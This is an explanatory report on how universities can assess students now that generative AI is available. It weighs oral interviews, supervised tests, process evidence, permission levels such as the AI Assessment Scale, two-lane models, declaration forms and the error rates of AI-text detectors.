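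*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes an introductory programming course that let students use AI but interviewed them about their code. Almost all the students used AI for at least part of every assignment, mostly to find errors and explain code, and 27 of the 92 surveyed had it write code for them. Students in the course pasted more text into their programs than students had in earlier terms, when AI was banned, but the researchers found that they learned just as much as the earlier students.

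This is encouraging, but the interviews may not be the reason. The course also changed to a "flipped" format, in which students study new material before class and practice in class. The researchers also think much of the code that students pasted in earlier terms was AI-written, so those students can't serve as a comparison group without AI.

The main drawback is the time required. A teacher could question one student in five, chosen at random, which would cut the 40 hours to eight. Over five assignments, though, about a third of the class (0.8⁵ = 33%) would never be questioned. Random questioning may discourage students from delegating, but it can't certify the ability of those who weren't questioned. The MIT committee recommends oral exams and conversations about take-home work, and accepts that these would require more teaching assistants and perhaps smaller classes.

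Oral questions can be harder for students who stammer, have social anxiety or are still learning the language. A teacher can give them the topics in advance, allow pauses, or let them write their answers in a supervised room. Oral questioning is also harder to keep fair than a written exam, because students get different questions and the teacher knows who is answering. A fixed set of questions and a simple marking guide help.

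An interview won't catch a student who had a model write the work and then studied it thoroughly. That student has still learned what the teacher wanted if the assignment was meant to teach a concept such as braking distance. But if it was meant to teach students to write a good argument, the student has shown only that they can explain one.

### Unaided tests on what students made

When students write questions for a shared bank, a teacher can use the bank for a paper test in class a week after they submit them. The teacher picks ten questions, checks the answers and changes the details. Dan's question might ask for the stopping distance from 30 m/s, which is 72 m because tripling the speed multiplies the distance by nine. Ana, who pasted in her question about a red blood cell in pure water, might have to say what happens in very salty water, where the cell shrinks.

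The details should change because students could otherwise memorise the answer key. The test also gives everyone a reason to question a wrong key in the bank, since they may have to rely on what they learned from it. The test takes few resources, and because it is short and can be held often, no single result matters much. Anxious students may find it easier than a final exam, though some students will still need extra time.

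The closest evidence comes from the research methods course that Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati studied, where the midterms repeated the homework task without help. The gap between LLM users and other students narrowed over the term, though the study can't show that the tests caused this.

Ten altered questions test students' physics but not their ability to write questions. To test that, the teacher could show the class a new problem and ask each student for one believable wrong answer and the mistake that would lead to it. Marking 200 responses at two minutes each would take about seven hours.

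### Marks for judging and revising

A teacher can also change what earns marks. Dan's question might be worth four marks out of ten, with the other six for spotting his weakest option, explaining which advice he accepted and using his classmates' answers to improve his explanation. A student who pasted in a perfect question would get only four marks.

Two studies offer indirect evidence that giving marks for judgement makes students judge better, but neither tested this. In Ates's trial, students who judged their own drafts before seeing GPT-5's comments later wrote better arguments without help, though they also worked longer. On the RiPPLE platform, where marks mainly rewarded effort, students revised only 9% of their reviews after a model commented on them.

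Students can also easily have a model write their reasons, and a teacher who rewards fluent accounts will reward ones the model made up. One safer version takes place in class. Every student gets the same question containing an error, such as the claim that a thrown ball has zero acceleration at the top of its path, and earns marks for finding and correcting it. Marking is quick because the teacher already knows the answer.

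The teacher should mark the quality of the reason and ignore the polish of the writing, or the marks will favour confident writers. Collecting the reasons on one form also helps, because five small tasks with five deadlines would burden students who find it hard to organise their work, including some with ADHD.

### Process evidence

Process evidence, such as notes, drafts, conversations with a model and version histories, shows how a student made a piece of work. Advance HE recommends assessing drafts, reflections and short discussions as well as the final submission. The MIT committee suggests that students work on platforms that save their versions and hand in the history with the assignment. If a student submits a report a few minutes after starting it, and comparable work takes hours, the teacher can ask how the student wrote it.

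Timing can suggest where text came from but can't prove it. The software in the programming course recorded every paste but not the source of text copied from outside the code editor, which might have been a model, the student's own notes or an earlier version of the assignment. A long history of small changes doesn't prove that the student did the thinking either.

These records can also mislead teachers about students who work in unusual ways. A student who dictates because of a disability may add whole paragraphs at once, and one who drafts by hand and types the result will seem to have written an essay without changing a word. Teachers should say before the assignment what they will collect and why, and accept photographs of handwritten notes.

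The MIT committee notes that version histories often help students reflect on how their ideas developed, which may be their best use. Some academics doubt that they make assessment any more secure. In a comment on Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students*, Charles Knight argues that notes and documentation don't fix take-home assessment, which universities keep because it is cheap. Aformeziem, a doctoral student at the University of Strathclyde, agrees that every credible alternative takes more staff time per student. Process evidence is probably most useful when a conversation follows it.

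### Bans and permission levels

Rules about AI tell students which uses are acceptable without changing the task. The simplest rule is a ban, which is clear and is reasonable for a task that students can't learn from if a model does it. But the MIT committee warns that a ban on AI outside class is hard to enforce and risks missed violations and false accusations.

Many teachers therefore set a level for each assignment. The best-known scheme is the AI Assessment Scale, which Mike Perkins, Leon Furze and colleagues published in 2024 and later revised. Its five levels are:

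- No AI
- AI planning, in which students may use AI to explore ideas and prepare
- AI collaboration, in which students may also draft and improve work with AI but must evaluate and change its output
- Full AI, in which students may use it throughout
- AI exploration, in which students use it creatively to solve problems in new ways

For Dan's assignment, a teacher might choose "no AI" for the draft and either "AI planning" or "AI collaboration" for the criticism. Neither of the last two fits exactly, because Dan may ask the model to find faults but not to write new text. The MIT committee proposes a simpler set of rules, under which AI is unrestricted, limited to support, required or prohibited. It expects the "support" level to suit many courses but to need the most explanation, because students and teachers disagree about whether having a model write an outline counts as support.

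Good rules still help students who want to do the right thing. The MIT committee recommends giving a reason with every rule, such as explaining that students who use a model miss practice they need for the exam. The QAA, a British body that reviews university quality, found in *New research reveals the variability of policies, practices and student experience* (2026) that rules differ between universities. It also found that rules are applied differently across departments, modules and teachers in the same university, and that this inconsistency confuses staff and students.

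The levels state how students may use AI but can't enforce those limits. A student can have a model write an entire assignment labeled "AI planning," and the teacher will usually see only a good essay.

### The two-lane approach

The University of Sydney stopped trying to limit AI use in open assignments because it had no dependable way to enforce the limits. Its "two-lane" approach has a secure lane, where students show what they can do under supervision, and an open lane, where they may use AI and teachers are responsible for helping them use it well. A course can still advise against certain uses, but the marks that certify a student's ability come from the secure lane.

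The University of Bath has adopted a similar "two lane model", according to *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026). Each assessment either takes place in a closed environment without AI or assumes that students will use it. Fleming, a director at the Office for Students, and Harrison-Graves, of Advance HE, believe this has made Bath's assessments more resilient, but they give no figures.

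Sydney's approach has an advantage over permission levels because the open lane has no limits on AI use for students to break. If the open lane counts for little of the grade, though, students may hand all of it to a model and arrive at the supervised exam without the practice. But if it counts for a lot, a degree again partly certifies what a model can do. The approach therefore depends on open tasks that students see a reason to do themselves, and on secure tasks that test the same skills.

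### Do students follow the rules?

Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 6,000 students at British universities. Among those who used AI, 67% said they would not use it for any part of an assessment if told not to. That is fairly reassuring, but a third did not promise to comply, and some of the others may have given the answer they thought they should. Almost a third of students in the same survey said they didn't use AI in their studies at all, whereas 6% of HEPI's respondents had never used it for assessed work. Results like these depend heavily on how the questions are worded and which students are surveyed.

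Actual behaviour looks worse where researchers have estimated it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. From 2023, every applicant had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. In the 2025 cycle, 56% still submitted at least one essay that GPTZero, a commercial detector, classified with high confidence as mainly AI-written.

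This evidence comes from applicants, and an application may matter more to them than one piece of coursework does to a student. The admissions office didn't check for AI systematically, so the case shows what a signed promise achieves without enforcement. The 56% is a detector's estimate and is probably low, because it leaves out applicants who used AI for only part of an essay.

Some students break rules that they agree with. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’* describes a YouGov survey that asked about several ways of creating graded work with AI. Depending on the method, between 41% and 58% of the students who had used it called it unacceptable. Pressure from classmates may be part of the reason, since students may expect lower marks if they follow a rule that others break. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites a study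 by Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon in which 39.9% of Dartmouth undergraduates felt they had to use AI on out-of-class assignments because so many of their peers did.

### Declarations of AI use

Many courses ask students to declare how they used AI so that teachers can learn how students work without penalizing honest ones, but few students seem to declare everything. According to QS Insights Magazine, a 2024 study by Chahna Gonsalves at King's Business School in London found that 74% of students who used AI did not declare it, although the declaration form was compulsory.

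Interviews in *Wording Matters* (2026) suggest why some students hide their AI use. Some thought admitting it could cost them marks. One recalled a course that banned AI but had no visible way of enforcing the ban. Others didn't disclose their use because of the stigma, having constantly heard teachers condemn AI. When a teacher openly accepted AI and asked only for attribution, students described attribution as routine.

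If markers give lower marks, even unconsciously, to work declared as using AI, declaration forms penalise students who fill them in honestly. Wonkhe suggests that declarations "may be making things worse". Declarations can also mislead teachers. The London School of Economics' *AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses* found no significant difference in grades in two courses between students who declared using AI and those who did not, but the second group may include students who used it without saying so.

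Declarations of AI use are more useful when they don't affect the mark and the teacher asks about something specific, such as which suggestion the student rejected. They then become part of teaching students judgement. They can catch students who hand the task over to a model only if those students report themselves.

### What AI-text detectors can and can't show

Some teachers use AI-text detectors, which estimate from patterns in the writing whether a model produced it. These detectors can flag a person's own writing (a false positive) or miss text from a model (a false negative).

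Published error rates for AI detectors vary widely. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) cites a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues as the best-known example. The seven detectors tested wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. All seven flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one flagged 89. The sample was small, and the tools are now old.

A much larger study found the same problem, but results varied widely between tools. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. The false-positive rate was 100% for one detector, 25.2% for another and 0.0% for a third. After human editors corrected the manuscripts, some detectors rated them more likely to be AI-written and others less. The scores depended partly on style, even though people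 had written every version. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts, and the test didn't include the commercial products that universities usually buy.

GPTZero did much better in the study of admissions essays. It flagged almost no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and there was no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often. This supports using a good detector to estimate how common AI writing is in a large group, but it doesn't make the result for one student reliable enough to justify punishment.

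The share of flagged essays that really are AI-written depends on how many students use AI, as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and a university runs 1,000 essays through it:

| AI-written essays | False-positive rate | AI-written essays flagged | Students' own essays flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 180 | 8 | 96% |
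| 200 | 10% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 20 | 1% | 18 | 9.8 | 65% |

The detector is as accurate in the last row as in the first, but about a third of the students it flags there did nothing wrong. Even with a 1% error rate, an honest student who submitted 40 essays over a degree would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They are probably not independent, because a detector that mistakes a student's style for AI writing will keep flagging it, which is worse for that student.

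A label such as "98% AI-generated" is also easy to misread. Schnell notes that a reader could take it as the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks AI-written. None of these is the probability that the student broke a rule. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) adds that a single score doesn't distinguish a fully AI-written text from one a student wrote with some help, which the course may have allowed.

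In July 2025, the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales published four cases about AI, having upheld or partly upheld three of the students' complaints. Aformeziem describes one student, a second-language speaker of English, who told a misconduct panel about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession of paraphrasing with AI. The software used to accuse another student, who is autistic, had already wrongly flagged an earlier piece of their work. The university eventually cleared the student.

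Several universities have stopped using AI detectors. Waterloo in Canada dropped Turnitin's AI detection in September 2025, and Curtin in Australia followed in January 2026. The University of Oxford's *The question of AI detection* endorses no detector for academic decisions, and MIT's disciplinary committee does not consider a detector's output sufficient evidence on its own. The bodies that set school exams in Britain are more open to detectors. According to Jisc (2025), the British agency for digital technology in education, their guidance allows detection tools as one part of a "holistic approach" that considers all the available information.

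A teacher could use an AI detector's score only as a reason to ask a student about the work. This is much better than treating it as proof, but if the detector flags non-native speakers more often, they will face more questions. Questioning everyone, or a random sample, avoids this and can also catch students whose AI-written work the detector missed.

### Should exams replace coursework?

If teachers can't tell who wrote an essay, there seems to be a strong case for no longer counting essays towards a degree. Employers and patients want to know what a graduate can do, and take-home marks no longer show this reliably. These marks also partly depend on what students can afford, which is hard to defend. The MIT committee notes that some of its students can pay $200 a month for the best AI systems and many others can't.

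But the same committee warns against moving too much weight to exams. Students have less reason to struggle through long problem sets and projects that hardly count toward the grade, and a timed test leaves little room for careful thought. An MIT degree has long signalled that a graduate can solve difficult problems independently over time, which a two-hour exam can't show. A course that certifies only what an exam can test may also end up teaching only those skills.

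Changing the weights alone doesn't resolve this. Suppose coursework counts for 60%, a supervised exam counts for 40%, and the overall pass mark is 40. A student who gets 90 for coursework done by a model and 25 in the exam finishes with 64. Even if the exam counts for 70%, the student still passes with 44.5. A minimum exam mark of 40 would fail this student, however high the coursework mark. But it would also fail an honest student who gets 75 for coursework, then freezes in the exam and gets 38, although their overall mark under the original weights is about 60.

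A second chance in another form, such as an oral exam or a longer supervised task, would protect honest students without passing those who had relied on a language model. It would add little work if only students near the minimum mark needed it. Coursework could then count for enough marks to be worth doing, but nobody would pass on coursework alone. This proposal is based on the arithmetic and would need testing in real courses.

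A department could list the abilities its degree is meant to develop and test each one under supervision at least once, perhaps through an exam in one module and a defended project in another. The other modules would not need supervised assessment, so their staff could use that time for feedback. Teachers would need to agree on the list, which is harder than letting each of them set their own exam.

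The MIT committee also opposes limiting the number of top grades, because competition for them would increase the temptation to use AI. It wants the university to consider other ways of recording achievement, such as portfolios. Portfolios would need checks too, because students could fill them with AI-generated work.

Universities disagree less about whether to limit overreliance than about how to pay for it. HEPI's *Verifiable judgment* argues for oral exams, supervised problem-solving and portfolios, and wants the Office for Students to audit universities' AI assessment policies as a condition of registration. But McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, objects that university leaders already know what they should do and need more help doing it with little money and some resistance from their own staff. Most courses could run supervised tests on what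 a class has already written, which take about two hours for 200 students, but questioning every student about every assignment would require a university to hire more people or set fewer assignments.
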